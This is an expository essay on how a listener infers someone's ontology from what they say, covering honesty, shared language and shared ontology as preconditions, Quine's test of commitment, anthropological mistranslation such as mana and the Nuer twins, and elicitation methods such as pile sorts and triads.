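# Working out an agent's ontology from what it says: the method and its three preconditions

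## What does it mean to learn someone's ontology from what they say?

An agent's ontology is the set of things, and kinds of thing, that the agent takes the world to contain. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists.) People mostly learn one another's ontologies by talking. For example, a stranger on a train might say that the back bedroom of their house is draughty, the window frames are rotten, and the ghost on the stairs knocks the pictures crooked at night. A listener could then list some of the kinds of thing the stranger believes in: houses, bedrooms, windows, draughts, pictures and ghosts. The stranger never said "there are windows" or "ghosts exist", so the listener inferred these beliefs from what the stranger said about the house.

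For her 2014 book *Co-habiting with Ghosts*, the geographer Caron Lipman interviewed members of thirteen households in England and Wales who believed they shared their homes with a ghost. Thomas's *Review of Caron Lipman, Co-habiting with Ghosts* mentions pictures askew on walls, feelings of a presence, and a grandmother's ghost who taps her grandson on the cheek if he leaves the television on. If the speaker meant that last detail, a listener can infer that the speaker believes this ghost is a dead relative, can touch the living, and objects to the television being left on.

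### Concepts, beliefs and reports

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), DelRivo describes an ontology as made up of concepts and beliefs. DelRivo wrote the essay out of worry that advanced AI might come to think in concepts that people lack. A concept is a mental category that an agent uses to sort things and form beliefs about them. In one of DelRivo's examples, a chess player who has the concept of a pawn can apply it to any piece of wood that serves as one. A belief is something the agent holds true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone who believes that there is eggplant for dinner holds that proposition true.

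An inventory of what someone takes to exist depends on both their concepts and their beliefs. The stranger has the concept of a ghost and believes that ghosts exist. The listener on the train may also have the concept, and follow every word about the stairs, without believing that ghosts exist.

Belief also comes in degrees, which a plain list of kinds doesn't show. In YouGov's *Belief in the Supernatural* (2025), a May survey of US adults, 20% said ghosts definitely exist and another 31% said they probably do. When YouGov asked that October which of several beings people regard as real, 38% said they believe in ghosts, the Miami Herald reported.

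A verbal report is anything a speaker says, writes or assents to that someone else treats as evidence of what the speaker thinks. The stranger's complaints about the house are verbal reports, and so is a "yes" to a pollster. The ontology is in the speaker's head and the listener has only the reports, so the whole method is to infer the ontology from the reports.

The inference has to cover kinds of things as well as individual things. DelRivo calls a change of mind about a particular entity an ontic shift, and a change of mind about an entire class an ontological shift. If the stranger on the train comes to believe there is a second ghost in the cellar, that is an ontic shift, whereas giving up on ghosts altogether after reading a book about old plumbing would be an ontological one.

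DelRivo also counts it as an ontological change when a person keeps a class of entities but radically revises what its members fundamentally are. DelRivo's example is the move from thinking of things as a union of essence (what a thing must be) and accident (what it merely happens to be) to thinking of them as brute quantities of stuff. This kind of change is harder to spot, because someone who made that move would still talk about tables and dogs in the same words. Likewise, the stranger might come to think of the ghost as a kind of recording in the walls rather than a dead person, but still say "the ghost was on the stairs again last night", so a listener who only kept a list of nouns would miss the change.

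### The usual method and what it requires

DelRivo calls the question "what ontology does this agent have?" the ontology specification problem. An agent might think of the world in terms of atoms and the void, classical physics, quantum mechanics, or everyday middle-sized objects such as tables, chairs and people. DelRivo also breaks the question into narrower ones. One is whether some item in one's own ontology, such as the concept of a human being, appears anywhere in the other agent's. Another is what the agent is thinking in terms of on a given occasion, such as which physics it uses when it predicts the movement of a planet.

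These narrower questions can have different answers because, as DelRivo points out, an agent need not have exactly one ontology, and humans do not. For example, according to the review of Lipman's book in Society and Space, some of her householders let the experience of a ghost sit alongside a rational belief system that appears to deny it. One told her, "Even though I know I don't know – I'm absolutely sure". That person's beliefs are probably too untidy for a yes-or-no answer about whether their ontology contains ghosts.

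DelRivo writes that we normally work out another person's ontology from the outside, by asking what they believe and deriving an ontology from the content of their answers. (The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a strict test for how this derivation should go.) The method works only if the other person is honest, has a language, and shares an ontology with the listener, "at least in rough outline".

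DelRivo says that when we can't converse with an agent, we attribute concepts and beliefs to it pragmatically, choosing whichever ones make useful sense of its behaviour. This is the only strategy available for animals, and it leaves many questions unanswered, such as whether a dog really loves its owner or has any representation of a human being at all.

The language condition should be split into two requirements. DelRivo asks only that the speaker have a language, but a listener who wants to use the method must also understand it. A dog doesn't meet the first requirement, because it has no language in which to list what it believes in, and translation can't fix that. Someone who speaks only Basque does meet it, and a listener who knows no Basque can meet the second by hiring an interpreter or learning the language. "A shared language" is shorthand for both requirements.

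Even the second requirement is less simple than it looks when both parties seem to speak the same language. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that "interpretation is domestic as well as foreign". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that we understand a neighbour and a total foreigner in essentially the same way, but have more and better information about the neighbour. Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* recounts that Davidson at first made the stronger claim that all understanding of another's speech involves radical interpretation, which means working out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together without knowing either in advance. He later gave up that claim. In ordinary life people simply assume that the other person's words mean what their own do, and the method relies on this assumption, which is mostly but not always safe.

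### Why these conditions

The items on the list are connected because what a speaker says depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Suppose a stranger says "There's a ghost on the stairs". They may mean by "ghost" what the listener means and believe one is there, or they may use "ghost" for a patch of cold air and believe only in the patch of cold air. Davidson, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, called a speaker's holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", namely what the words mean and what the speaker believes. A listener who knew either one could work out the other, but a listener who knows neither has what the encyclopedia calls "too many unknowns".

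The stranger's purpose in speaking is another unknown. They may want to inform the listener, pass the time, or put off a potential buyer. The review in Society and Space raises the question of whether the householders Lipman interviewed would have told their stories differently to Richard Wiseman, a sceptical psychologist, or to Tony Stockwell, a "psychic detective". Purpose also matters in a court case recounted in the London Review of Books' *Hearth of Darkness*. Helen Akley had written about the ghosts in her New York house for *Reader's Digest* and a local newspaper. A buyer named Stambovsky later argued that he should be able to break the contract because no one had told him about the ghosts before the sale. The court agreed, and declared that "as a matter of law, the house is haunted." The judges wrote this in plain English and were not lying, but they were settling a contract dispute,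 so the sentence is not a good reason to include ghosts in their ontology.

What a speaker says depends on what they believe, what their words mean, and why they are speaking. To work out the beliefs, the listener has to know the other two. If the speaker is honest, the listener can assume they are trying to say what they think. The listener also needs to share the speaker's language to know what the words mean. They need a shared ontology as well, because even after identifying the belief, the listener can state it only in concepts they have.

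The psychologists Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), have a formal version of the listener's problem. In their model a listener hears an utterance $u$ and infers two things at once, the state of the world $w$ and the type of speaker $s$:

$$P_L(w, s \mid u) \propto P_S(u \mid w, s)\,P(s)\,P(w)$$

On the right, $P(w)$ and $P(s)$ are how likely the listener thought each possibility was before hearing anything, and $P_S(u \mid w, s)$ is how likely a speaker of that type, in that world, would be to say $u$. The variable $s$ can cover the speaker's topic, their background knowledge or even what they mean by a word. Goodman and Frank apply the model to a speaker who says that an electric kettle cost $1,000. The listener does not know whether the speaker is reporting the price or venting about it. Since hardly any kettle costs that much,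 the listener concludes that the speaker is probably venting.

The same arithmetic works for the ghost if $w$ stands for what the speaker believes. Suppose the listener starts with a 38% chance that the stranger believes in ghosts, which is YouGov's October figure, and an 80% chance that the stranger is speaking plainly rather than telling a yarn. A plain-speaking believer would mention a ghost half the time and a plain-speaking unbeliever one time in a hundred, while someone telling a yarn would mention one half the time whatever they believe. All these numbers except the 38% are invented. After hearing about the ghost, the listener should put the chance that the stranger is a believer at about 74%. If the listener knew that the stranger was speaking plainly, it would be about 97%. If they knew it was a yarn, they would learn nothing about the stranger's beliefs, and the chance would stay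 at 38%.

Each precondition lets the listener treat an unknown as known. Davidson did the same with his own two unknowns, holding one fixed while solving for the other. According to Ellis, he took this idea from the decision theorist Frank Ramsey.

The names of two of the preconditions are slightly misleading. "Honesty" has to mean more than not lying: the speaker must be trying to tell the listener explicitly what they believe. The owner of the $1,000 kettle and a person telling a ghost story by a campfire deceive nobody, but a listener who took either literally would be wrong about what they believe. "A shared ontology" is too strong a requirement if it means that both parties must believe in the same things. The sceptic on the train can learn that the stranger believes in ghosts without believing in them too. The sceptic needs the concept of a ghost and enough common ground about stairs,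 pictures and night-time to tell what the stranger is talking about. That may be all DelRivo means by a "rough outline".

### No answer, a wrong answer, and a wrong answer that looks right

When a precondition fails, the damage depends on whether the listener can tell. Sometimes the method gives no answer, as when the dog says nothing, or the Basque speaker talks for an hour and the listener has written nothing down. This is frustrating but fairly safe, because the listener knows they have learned nothing and can try something else.

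Sometimes the method gives an answer that is noticeably wrong. A traveller with a bad phrasebook concludes that their host believes the staircase eats pictures, finds this odd, and rechecks the phrasebook. A careless liar contradicts themselves, saying on Monday that there is a ghost on their stairs and on Tuesday that they have no stairs.

The serious trouble comes from an inventory that is coherent and fits everything the speaker said but is still false. A practised liar can cause this, and so can a word that two people use differently without noticing. For example, someone who says "my house is haunted" may not believe in ghosts. In a June 2005 poll of Americans, 37% said they believed in haunted houses (Lyons, *One-Third of Americans Believe Dearly May Not Have Departed*), and Gallup (2005) put belief in ghosts at 32% in its poll of the same dates. If both figures come from the same sample,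 at least about one respondent in twenty accepted haunted houses without saying they believed in ghosts, and "ghosts" would be the wrong entry for them. Omissions can also mislead. The reviewer in Society and Space finds a hint in Lipman's book that many people have such experiences at home but prefer not to call them hauntings, so a speaker who never mentions a ghost may not have ruled one out.

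A gap between the two ontologies is especially likely to cause this kind of error. Suppose the listener in the worked example instead finds ghosts so absurd that they start with a 1% chance that the stranger believes in one. The remark about the stairs raises this to only about 4%, and the listener is 89% sure that the stranger is making up a story. The same reasoning gave the right result for the kettle, but if the stranger is sincere, it gives the wrong one here, and the listener leaves the train without noticing the mistake.

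A listener who lacks a concept altogether is worse off. DelRivo imagines a contemporary physicist who arrives in the year 500 with some electronics and struggles to explain how they work. Even if the physicist is honest and speaks fluent Latin, a local listener has no concept of an electron and still has to write something down. "Tiny spirits that live in copper" would fit much of what the physicist said.

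## How does one get from sentences to a list of what the speaker believes in?

Copying out the nouns in a speaker's sentences is a simple but unreliable way to list what the speaker believes in. The listener on the train wrote down "ghosts" after the stranger said that a ghost knocks the pictures crooked, but a sceptic who says "there is no ghost on your stairs" uses the same noun. Also, someone who says they did a favour for a friend's sake does not believe in sakes.

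Quine (1948) offers a stricter test in *On What There Is*, which begins with a puzzle about denying that something exists. An imagined philosopher, McX, argues that the winged horse Pegasus must exist in some sense, because otherwise anyone who said "Pegasus is not" would be talking about nothing. Quine answers with a device of Bertrand Russell's. He replaces the name with a description, such as "the winged horse that Bellerophon captured", so that the denial becomes "it is not the case that exactly one thing is a winged horse that Bellerophon captured". This sentence doesn't name Pegasus, so it can make sense even if Pegasus doesn't exist. Quine thinks any name can be replaced in this way, and concludes that names are irrelevant to what a speaker takes to exist. The relevant words are "something", "nothing" and "everything".

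### Quine's test

The listener first collects the sentences the speaker accepts, then rewrites them in first-order logic. This is a formal language with variables such as $x$ and $y$, predicates such as "is a ghost", connecting words such as "and", "not" and "if", and two quantifiers. The quantifier $\exists x$ means "there is at least one thing $x$ such that", and $\forall x$ means "for every thing $x$". The things a variable can stand for are its range.

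The last step is to ask what the range must contain for the sentences to be true. Whatever it must contain is an ontological commitment of those sentences, and of anyone who accepts them. "There's a ghost on the stairs" becomes:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,(\text{Ghost}(x) \land \text{Staircase}(y) \land \text{On}(x,y))$$

In words, there is at least one thing $x$ and at least one thing $y$ such that $x$ is a ghost, $y$ is a staircase and $x$ is on $y$. This is true only if the range contains a ghost and a staircase, so ghosts and staircases both go on the list.

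Durante (2018), in *Ontological Commitment*, contrasts "there are ghosts" with "ghosts are diaphanous", which goes into logic as:

$$\forall y\,(\text{Ghost}(y) \rightarrow \text{Diaphanous}(y))$$

This is false only if some ghost is not diaphanous. If there are no ghosts at all, it is true, so a sceptic can accept it and still not believe in ghosts. Durante also gives a compact version of the test. If $T$ is a set of sentences and $\models$ means "has as a logical consequence", then:

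$$T \text{ is committed to } P\text{s} \iff T \models \exists x\,P(x)$$

Quine applies the test to several sentences. "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs, but not an extra thing called whiteness. "Some zoological species are cross-fertile" does require species, which are abstract, because the "something" that is cross-fertile is a species, not an animal. Anyone who says there is a prime number between 1000 and 1010 is committed to numbers, though most people would agree about the prime without ever having wondered whether numbers exist.

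A list of a speaker's commitments can include things the speaker has no beliefs about, because what people say has consequences they haven't considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* notes that on one version of the test, "there are elephants" carries a commitment to mammals, even in a language that can't express the concept. On that version, a toddler who points out an elephant is committed to mammals without having any beliefs about them. The test identifies what must exist if the speaker is right, but the listener still has to judge how much of that the speaker has noticed.

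The sceptic on the train must also decide how to write the entry for the stranger. Quine noticed that he could not say "there are things that McX believes in and I don't" without admitting that there are such things, so he described McX's sentences instead. The sceptic's entry should likewise read something like "accepts 'there are ghosts'". The sceptic needs the concept of a ghost to understand this entry, and can't replace the concept with the things it applies to. Durante explains why with "there are unicorns" and "there are centaurs". Neither unicorns nor centaurs exist, so only the two concepts can distinguish a believer in one from a believer in the other.

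### Three holes in a cheese

Most of the difficulty lies in rewriting the sentences into logic. *Holes* (Lewis and Lewis, 1970) is a dialogue in which Bargle gets Argle, who believes only in material objects, to agree that there are holes in a piece of Gruyère. Holes don't seem to be made of matter, so Argle appears to have given up his view.

Suppose that the cheese has three holes. Bargle would rewrite "there are three holes in this cheese" as follows, with $H(x)$ for "$x$ is a hole in this cheese":

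$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\,(H(x) \land H(y) \land H(z) \land x \neq y \land y \neq z \land x \neq z)$$

That is, there are at least three different things, each of which is a hole in this cheese. A longer formula would rule out a fourth. For this to be true, the range of the variables has to contain holes.

Argle replies that "there are holes in it" only describes the shape of the cheese, as "it is a dodecahedron" would. On his reading the sentence is:

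$$\exists x\,(\text{ThisCheese}(x) \land \text{TriplyPerforated}(x))$$

Argle's version requires only a piece of cheese. But he now needs a new predicate for every number of holes, and he loses some simple inferences. Bargle's version implies that there are at least two holes, while Argle's implies nothing about being doubly perforated until someone adds a rule. Bargle then remarks that there are as many holes in his cheese as crackers on his plate, and asks Argle to say that without inventing another predicate, which Argle can't do.

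Argle then changes his position and says that there are holes after all, but that each hole is a material object, namely its own lining. This version keeps the form of Bargle's formula and lets its variables range over bits of cheese. It also has problems. Any hole has many linings, some thicker and some thinner, so counting linings gives far too many holes. Argle has to say that two linings are "the same hole" when they share a part that is itself a hole, and that three holes are three linings of which no two are the same hole in this sense. He also needs a second dictionary entry for "surrounds", because a lining surrounds its hole, which on this view is the lining itself, and ordinary things don't surround themselves.

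A shopper who says "there are three holes in this cheese" is committed to immaterial holes, to cheese alone, or to linings made of cheese, depending on who rewrites the sentence. In *Counting the Holes*, Casati and Varzi (2004) have a character object that the ordinary way of counting holes still requires an explicit theory of holes, while Mollica (2022), in *Argle Victorious*, defends the view that holes are linings.

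The same choice comes up with "My house is haunted". It could mean "there is a ghost in my house", or "haunted" could just describe the house, as "perforated" describes the cheese. That may be how some of the Americans polled in 2005 could accept haunted houses without saying they believed in ghosts.

### The objection from paraphrase

Jackson's *Ontological Commitment and Paraphrase* (1980) starts from the idea that people take on commitments through the sentences they assent to, and argues that paraphrase is then a problem for theories like Quine's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as a dilemma and traces it to William Alston in 1958. If "the cheese is perforated" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "there are holes in the cheese", the two sentences require the same things to exist. Argle can say that this shows the original never required holes, but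 Bargle can equally say that "perforated" required them all along. If the two sentences are true in different circumstances, Argle has changed the subject, and his original remark still commits him to whatever it did before.

The encyclopedia's preferred reply is that a paraphrase is not meant to capture what the original required. Quine asked only that it serve whatever purposes of the original seem worth serving. On his view, most everyday sentences have no settled commitments. A philosopher who offers a paraphrase is making a vague view precise, and can then be held to the precise version.

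This reply helps Argle, who is present and can offer his own paraphrases. It helps the listener on the train much less, because the stranger has offered no paraphrase. If the listener supplies one, the resulting inventory is partly the listener's own work.

Durante quotes a 1939 remark by Quine that suggests a way round this. Quine proposed that a word stands for something in a person's usage if that person accepts the step from a sentence containing the word to "there is something that…". A listener can ask the speaker whether they accept that step. Argle, in his first position, refuses to go from "there are holes in the cheese" to "there are holes". The stranger might agree that there is something on the stairs, that it is the same one as last week, and that there is only one of it, or might say "well, it's just a funny old house". This is probably the most usable form of the test with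 non-philosophers. Its weakness is that a speaker who has never considered the question may make up an answer on the spot.

### Ontology and ideology

Even a perfect list of commitments would leave out much of how a person thinks. Quine, in *Ontology and Ideology*, a short paper of 1951, separates two questions about a theory. Its ontology is what has to exist for the theory to be true. Its ideology is the range of ideas that someone can express in it. (The word has nothing to do with politics here, and Quine apologised for its associations.)

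His example from mathematics is a pair of theories about the real numbers, which include whole numbers, fractions and numbers such as $\sqrt{2}$. Both theories require exactly the real numbers to exist, so they have the same ontology. But only one of them can express "$x$ is a whole number", and this is a large difference. Alfred Tarski proved that a certain elementary theory of the real numbers is complete, meaning that every statement in its language can be proved or disproved. Kurt Gödel had proved that no such theory of the whole numbers can be completed. Tarski's theory therefore can't pick out the whole numbers, even though they are among the things it is about, because if it could, his result would contradict Gödel's.

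Two people can believe in the same things but have different concepts. For example, two neighbours might agree about every plant in a garden, though only one of them has the concept of a perennial. Their lists of plants match, but in November the other neighbour digs up the peonies, thinking they are dead. People can also share a concept when their lists differ. The sceptic and the stranger both have the concept of a ghost, but only the stranger's list includes ghosts.

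An account of someone's concepts therefore needs both halves. Quine's test finds the existence claims and says little about the concepts. It would miss the stranger who comes to think of the ghost as a recording in the walls, since "there is a ghost on the stairs" stays on the list throughout. Quine himself thought ideology the harder subject, because it depends on what words mean, and he considered the theory of meaning to be in a "miserable" state. His suggestion was to study it through translation, by asking which sentences of one language have an equivalent in another. (He later came to doubt that translation has a single right answer.)

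### Which sentences are literal?

A listener can't always take a speaker literally. Someone who says that she has butterflies in her stomach is not committed to the existence of butterflies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and people often talk this way. Philosophers disagree about how much ordinary speech is free of such commitments. David Lewis held that every ordinary, sincere use of "there is" commits the speaker to something's existence. Thomas Hofweber thinks that some uses don't, since a person who admires Sherlock Holmes can say "there is someone I admire" without believing that Holmes exists. Stephen Yablo doubts that anyone can clearly separate literal from figurative speech.

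Anthropologists face this problem across a whole language. Roger Keesing spent almost five years among the Kwaio of Malaita, in the Solomon Islands, and wrote a dictionary and a grammar of their language. From 1984 he argued that he and his colleagues had been reading metaphysical beliefs into other people's grammar and idioms.

Keesing's best-known case is *mana*. Since the 1890s anthropologists had described it as an invisible spiritual power that Pacific islanders seek from ghosts and gods. Keesing (1989), in *Exotic Readings of Cultural Texts*, points out that in the languages of Malaita the word is at root a verb meaning roughly "be effective", "be true" or "be successful". It becomes a noun only with a suffix, and then it is an abstract noun like "hotness". Keesing himself had translated the Kwaio form as a noun meaning "power", as he had learned to do as a student, until 1979, when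 he went back to his tapes to write a book on Kwaio religion and found the mistake. In the typical slip, which he describes elsewhere, a Melanesian prays to an ancestor "*mana* for me", and the anthropologist writes "give me *mana*".

In Quine's notation the slip is easy to see. "The garden is effective" needs only a garden:

$$\exists x\,(\text{Garden}(x) \land \text{Effective}(x))$$

"The garden has *mana*" needs a garden and some *mana* for it to have:

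$$\exists x\,\exists y\,(\text{Garden}(x) \land \text{Mana}(y) \land \text{Has}(x,y))$$

It is the same step as the one from "perforated" to "holes", except that here the translator took it and the speakers did not.

Earlier fieldworkers had come close to noticing this. Keesing quotes Raymond Firth, who "hammered away" at people on Tikopia to learn what *manu*, their form of the word, was in itself, but they kept telling him that the crops and the fish were *manu*. Ian Hogbin reported that nobody on Guadalcanal knew how it worked, and that apparently no one had thought about it until he asked.

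Some mistranslations were less subtle. Remo Guidieri, who worked with the Fataleka of Malaita, translated one sentence to mean that the truth speaks and scatters the embers of a fire, and he based a philosophy of memory on this translation. Keesing asked Fataleka speakers about the sentence, and they told him it means "the ancestor comes and talks to him". Guidieri had apparently confused "to him" with a similar phrase for embers.

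Better grammar would not have solved everything, because conventional metaphors can also be misread. Keesing's 1985 article, which appeared in French as *Métaphores conventionnelles et métaphysiques anthropologiques* (1996), discusses metaphors so conventional that speakers hardly notice them. English speakers talk about luck as a substance that some people have more of and as a lady who smiles on them, and they carry rabbits' feet. They hold many different views about chance, and a listener can't tell which from these idioms. A visiting anthropologist could easily conclude from them that English speakers believe in an invisible fluid that governs games of chance. When an anthropologist reports that some people regard the liver as the seat of the emotions, Keesing suspects that those people may mean no more by it than English speakers mean by a broken heart.

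He also thought the errors run in one direction because anthropologists make their names with exotic material. One distinguished colleague told him he had started a paper on how the people he studied talk about directions, decided halfway through that their system was basically the same as his own, and never finished it.

Keesing's evidence is strongest where a suffix or a native speaker can settle the matter, as with Guidieri's embers. The argument from metaphor shows only that an idiom is not enough to establish a belief. Keesing did not claim that it shows the belief is absent, and it can't, since some people who carry rabbits' feet do believe in luck. He also conceded that in parts of Melanesia and much of Polynesia people came to treat *mana* partly as a thing that chiefs have in varying amounts, and he suspected that political and religious hierarchy contributed to this.

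### Twins and birds

The most famous disputed sentence in this literature comes from the Nuer, a cattle-keeping people in South Sudan. E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported in *Nuer Religion* (1956) that the Nuer say twins are birds, not that twins are like birds. Yet they don't think twins have beaks or feathers, and in everyday life they treat twins as people.

Quine's test reveals little about the Nuer statement "twins are birds". The statement has the same form as "ghosts are diaphanous", so by itself it adds nothing to the list. Together with "there are twins", it implies that some birds are human beings. The Nuer list would still contain twins and birds, leaving open what the Nuer take a twin to be.

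Evans-Pritchard argued that the sentence "Twins are birds" leaves out a third party, God. The Nuer associate birds with the sky and so with God, and they regard a twin birth as a special act of God. The sentence is a kind of analogy, since twins and birds resemble each other in their relation to God. This reading removes the absurdity, but it replaces a three-word sentence with a piece of theology. A reader of Keesing will ask how much of that theology came from Evans-Pritchard rather than the Nuer.

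Dan Sperber, in *Apparently Irrational Beliefs* (1982), questioned whether such sentences have a definite meaning. While he was living among the Dorze of southern Ethiopia, an old man asked him to kill a dragon with a heart of gold. Sperber argued that people can accept a saying without having fully worked out what it claims. They hold as plain fact something like "what the elders say is true", and the saying sits inside that belief rather like a quotation. A pupil who has learned that light is both a wave and a particle may be in the same position. It is rational to believe a good teacher, even about something one only half understands.

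If Sperber is right, a listener who rewrites a half-understood saying in logic makes it more definite than it was for the speaker. The saying should then go on a separate list of formulas that the speaker accepts. One sign of a half-understood belief is that people draw few practical conclusions from it. In an earlier book, Sperber reported that the Dorze describe the leopard as a Christian animal that keeps the fasts of the Ethiopian church, yet guard their livestock just as carefully on fast days.

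Other anthropologists think the real mistake is explaining such statements away as metaphors. *Metaphor and Belief*, Sandor's reply to Keesing's 1985 article, calls it ethnocentric to turn other people's "facts" into what we would regard as meaningful fiction. The complaint has some force, because often a listener's only reason for hearing a metaphor is that the listener thinks the sentence would be false if taken literally. The sceptic on the train who started with a 1% chance that the stranger believed in ghosts made the same mistake, and heard a sincere report as a yarn. Ordinary behaviour doesn't prove that a statement is figurative either. Catholic doctrine holds that the consecrated bread really is the body of Christ, although it still looks and tastes like bread, so an outsider who recorded this as a metaphor would get the doctrine wrong.

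A listener who takes a statement at face value still has to say what "bird" covers if a person without feathers can be one. For this reason, the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro warns against assuming that a shared word has a shared meaning. Hanks (2014) counts Viveiros de Castro's "controlled equivocation" among the responses to the difficulty of translation.

Either a literal or a figurative reading of a sentence can be wrong, and a listener who has only the sentence can't tell which is. Keesing repeats a story about the anthropologist David French, whose Native American informants in Oregon became agitated whenever he drove them past a steep spot with a road sign about rolling rock. When French asked why, they said they were following the sign by watching out for Rolling Rock.

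## How do researchers collect and analyse what people say?

A researcher who doubts a sentence can ask more questions about it. Good's *Medicine, rationality, and experience* discusses a 1913 talk in which the anthropologist and physician W. H. R. Rivers described watching a healer in the Solomon Islands massage a woman's abdomen. As far as Rivers could tell, a European expert would have done it the same way, and the woman seemed to have chronic constipation. He learned only by asking about the treatment that the healer was trying to kill an octopus inside her. People told him that the tentacles tended to creep upwards and that the patient would die if they reached her head. They said the octopus had shrunk from very large to small after several days of massage, and they expected it to disappear soon.

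The details about the octopus's tentacles and size make it less likely that "an octopus in the body" was an idiom, like "butterflies in the stomach", because people were drawing conclusions from the octopus being there. But Rivers made up his questions as he went along, so another visitor might have asked different ones and been unable to compare the answers. Elicitation means using a fixed procedure to draw out verbal reports, so that researchers can ask many people the same questions.

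Many of these procedures come from anthropologists who disliked ready-made categories. According to Boster's *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, George Peter Murdock's students at Yale had to code hundreds of societies by features such as type of marriage and house walls, and felt that the codes did little justice to how the people themselves understood their lives. Charles Frake, an early practitioner of the new approach, told Cole, Dore and colleagues (1977), in *Conversation on Cognitive Anthro with C. O. Frake*, that the argument against ready-made categories came from linguistics. A linguist can't force a new language into the categories of Latin grammar, and has to find out what its own categories are. Frake recommended starting with the words people use for things, partly because, as Boster quotes him, "with verbal behavior we know how to begin."

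### Lists, piles and odd ones out

| Procedure | What the researcher asks | What the researcher records | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question frame | "What kinds of X are there?", then the same about each answer | Each term and the question it answered | A tree of kinds |
| Free list | "Name all the Xs you can think of" | The items and their order | The contents of a domain, with familiar items tending to come first |
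| Pile sort | "Which of these go together?" | Which items share a pile | Groups, including groups that have no name |
| Triads | "Which of these three is most different?" | The two items left over | A similarity score for every pair |

A free list is a sensible way to begin, because the researcher may not yet know what to ask about. If thirty people list illnesses, the names that most of them give early are probably well known. A name that only one person gives might be rare, or it might be a joke. A name missing from someone's list shows very little, since people forget to mention things they know well.

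Researchers then use question frames to arrange the names. If "skin disease" is one answer to "what kinds of illness are there?", the researcher asks what kinds of skin disease there are, and continues until people say there are no more kinds. Terms that answer the same question form a contrast set, and comparing them can reveal the features that distinguish them. Boster gives the example of Harold Conklin's analysis of the pronouns of Hanunóo, a Philippine language. Three yes-or-no features (whether the speaker is included, whether the hearer is included, and whether the group is as small as it can be) give eight combinations, and the language has exactly one pronoun for each.

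Few sets of words are so tidy. With six such features, a language would need 64 words to name every combination, but only 12 to name the feature values separately. Boster thinks this is one reason vocabularies more often form trees.

The level of the tree at which someone answers also matters. Frake (1961), in *The diagnosis of disease among the Subanun of Mindanao*, analysed the disease names of a people in the southern Philippines. When he had an infected swelling on his leg, he asked many people what it was called and got several different names. He first had to work out that they agreed about the leg but were answering at different levels. Some were distinguishing a skin disease from other sorts of illness, some an inflammation from other skin diseases, and some one kind of inflammation from other kinds. A researcher who counted the different answers would have found disagreement where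 there was none, because "What is this?" doesn't specify a level. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking a more specific question, such as "What kind of inflammation is this?"

### Categories without names

Researchers can use a frame to collect only the kinds that people have names for. Berlin, Breedlove and Raven (1968), in *Covert Categories and Folk Taxonomies*, looked for kinds without names among speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, mostly in Tenejapa in southern Mexico. They collected about 10,000 plant specimens with local people and had about fifty informants (people whose answers a researcher uses to learn how they or their community think).

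About 80% of Tzeltal plant names fall into four large named classes: trees, vines, grasses and herbs. The hierarchy below these classes is very flat. One informant divided trees directly into 166 kinds, 138 of which had no named subdivisions. One of the other 28 was oak, which had five kinds. Two of the five names don't contain the word for oak, but speakers consistently count both plants as oaks. A researcher who relied on the form of the names would have misclassified them.

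Berlin and colleagues found no generally accepted word for "plant", the category at the top of the taxonomy. Earlier researchers had reported one, and two informants confirmed it, but the vast majority said it meant something more like "forest". To see whether people had the category anyway, the researchers wrote plant and animal names on slips of paper and asked which names belonged together. Informants put the plants in one pile and the animals in another, so they seem to have a concept of a plant without a common word for it, which a list of their nouns would miss.

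The researchers then asked people to sort the names within each large class. One pile of vines contained a large gourd, a bottle gourd, a squash, a pumpkin and a perennial squash. Berlin and colleagues looked for structure inside this pile using triads, in which an informant groups two items out of three. Five items make ten triads, and each pair appears in three of them. One informant grouped the two gourds all three times, and the squash and the pumpkin all three times. He grouped the perennial squash twice with the squash and twice with the pumpkin, and never with a gourd. The result is a small tree with gourds on one branch and squashes on the other, with the perennial squash a little apart from the squash and the pumpkin.

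Triads work only for short lists. The number of sets of three among $n$ items is

$$\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}$$

which is 10 for five vines but 748,660 for the 166 kinds of tree. Sorting first breaks a long list into piles small enough to test.

The same informant also built a key to the five plants by repeatedly dividing them in two and naming the difference each time. He first separated hairy vines from spiny ones, which split the gourds from the squashes. Finally, he compared every pair and described the similarities and differences. The two gourds shared five of six relevant features, and the squash and the pumpkin shared five of seven. All three procedures gave much the same hierarchy. It also matches botanical classification fairly well, since both gourds belong to one species and the other three plants are separate species of a different genus. By the time of the paper, the researchers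 believed that the class of trees contained at least thirty unnamed groups.

People who are handed slips of paper and told to sort them may make piles even if they don't normally think in those groups. The anthropologist Ellen later made a broader complaint, that taxonomic approaches tend to find patterns which "reflect method as much as anything intrinsic to the data". Berlin and colleagues also depended on informants who could read and write Tzeltal and whom they had trained for the tasks. They knew that some anthropologists distrusted this, but thought that untrained people would be unable to convey many of their intuitions.

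Their best evidence against the worry came from outside the tests. While collecting plants, people often volunteered that certain ones "go together" or "are companions", which supports the claim that the groups existed before the tests. The agreement between the three vine tests is weaker support, because one person did all three and might have been trying to be consistent. The researchers report that other informants classified the vines similarly.

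### The cow is an hour long

Piles and triads show which things a person finds similar, but the similarity may be superficial, as when a plastic banana looks more like a banana than a banana tree does. In 1979 the psychologist Frank Keil instead asked people which descriptions make sense when applied to which things. "The cow is purple" makes sense, though it is false of any ordinary cow. "The cow is an hour long" doesn't make sense, and "the cow is not an hour long" is nearly as odd, seemingly because a cow is the wrong kind of thing to have a duration.

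*Nonsense and Sensibility* (Schmidt, Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2006) explains how judgements like these produce a tree. A predicate, such as "is green", spans a thing if it can sensibly be applied to it, truly or falsely. "Is green" spans cows, rocks and milk, and "is an hour long" spans football matches and conferences. "Is mentioned in songs" spans all of these and ideas too, so it goes at the top of the tree, with physical objects and events on separate branches below. Lower down, "is dead" separates living things from other things, and "forms puddles" separates liquids from solids.

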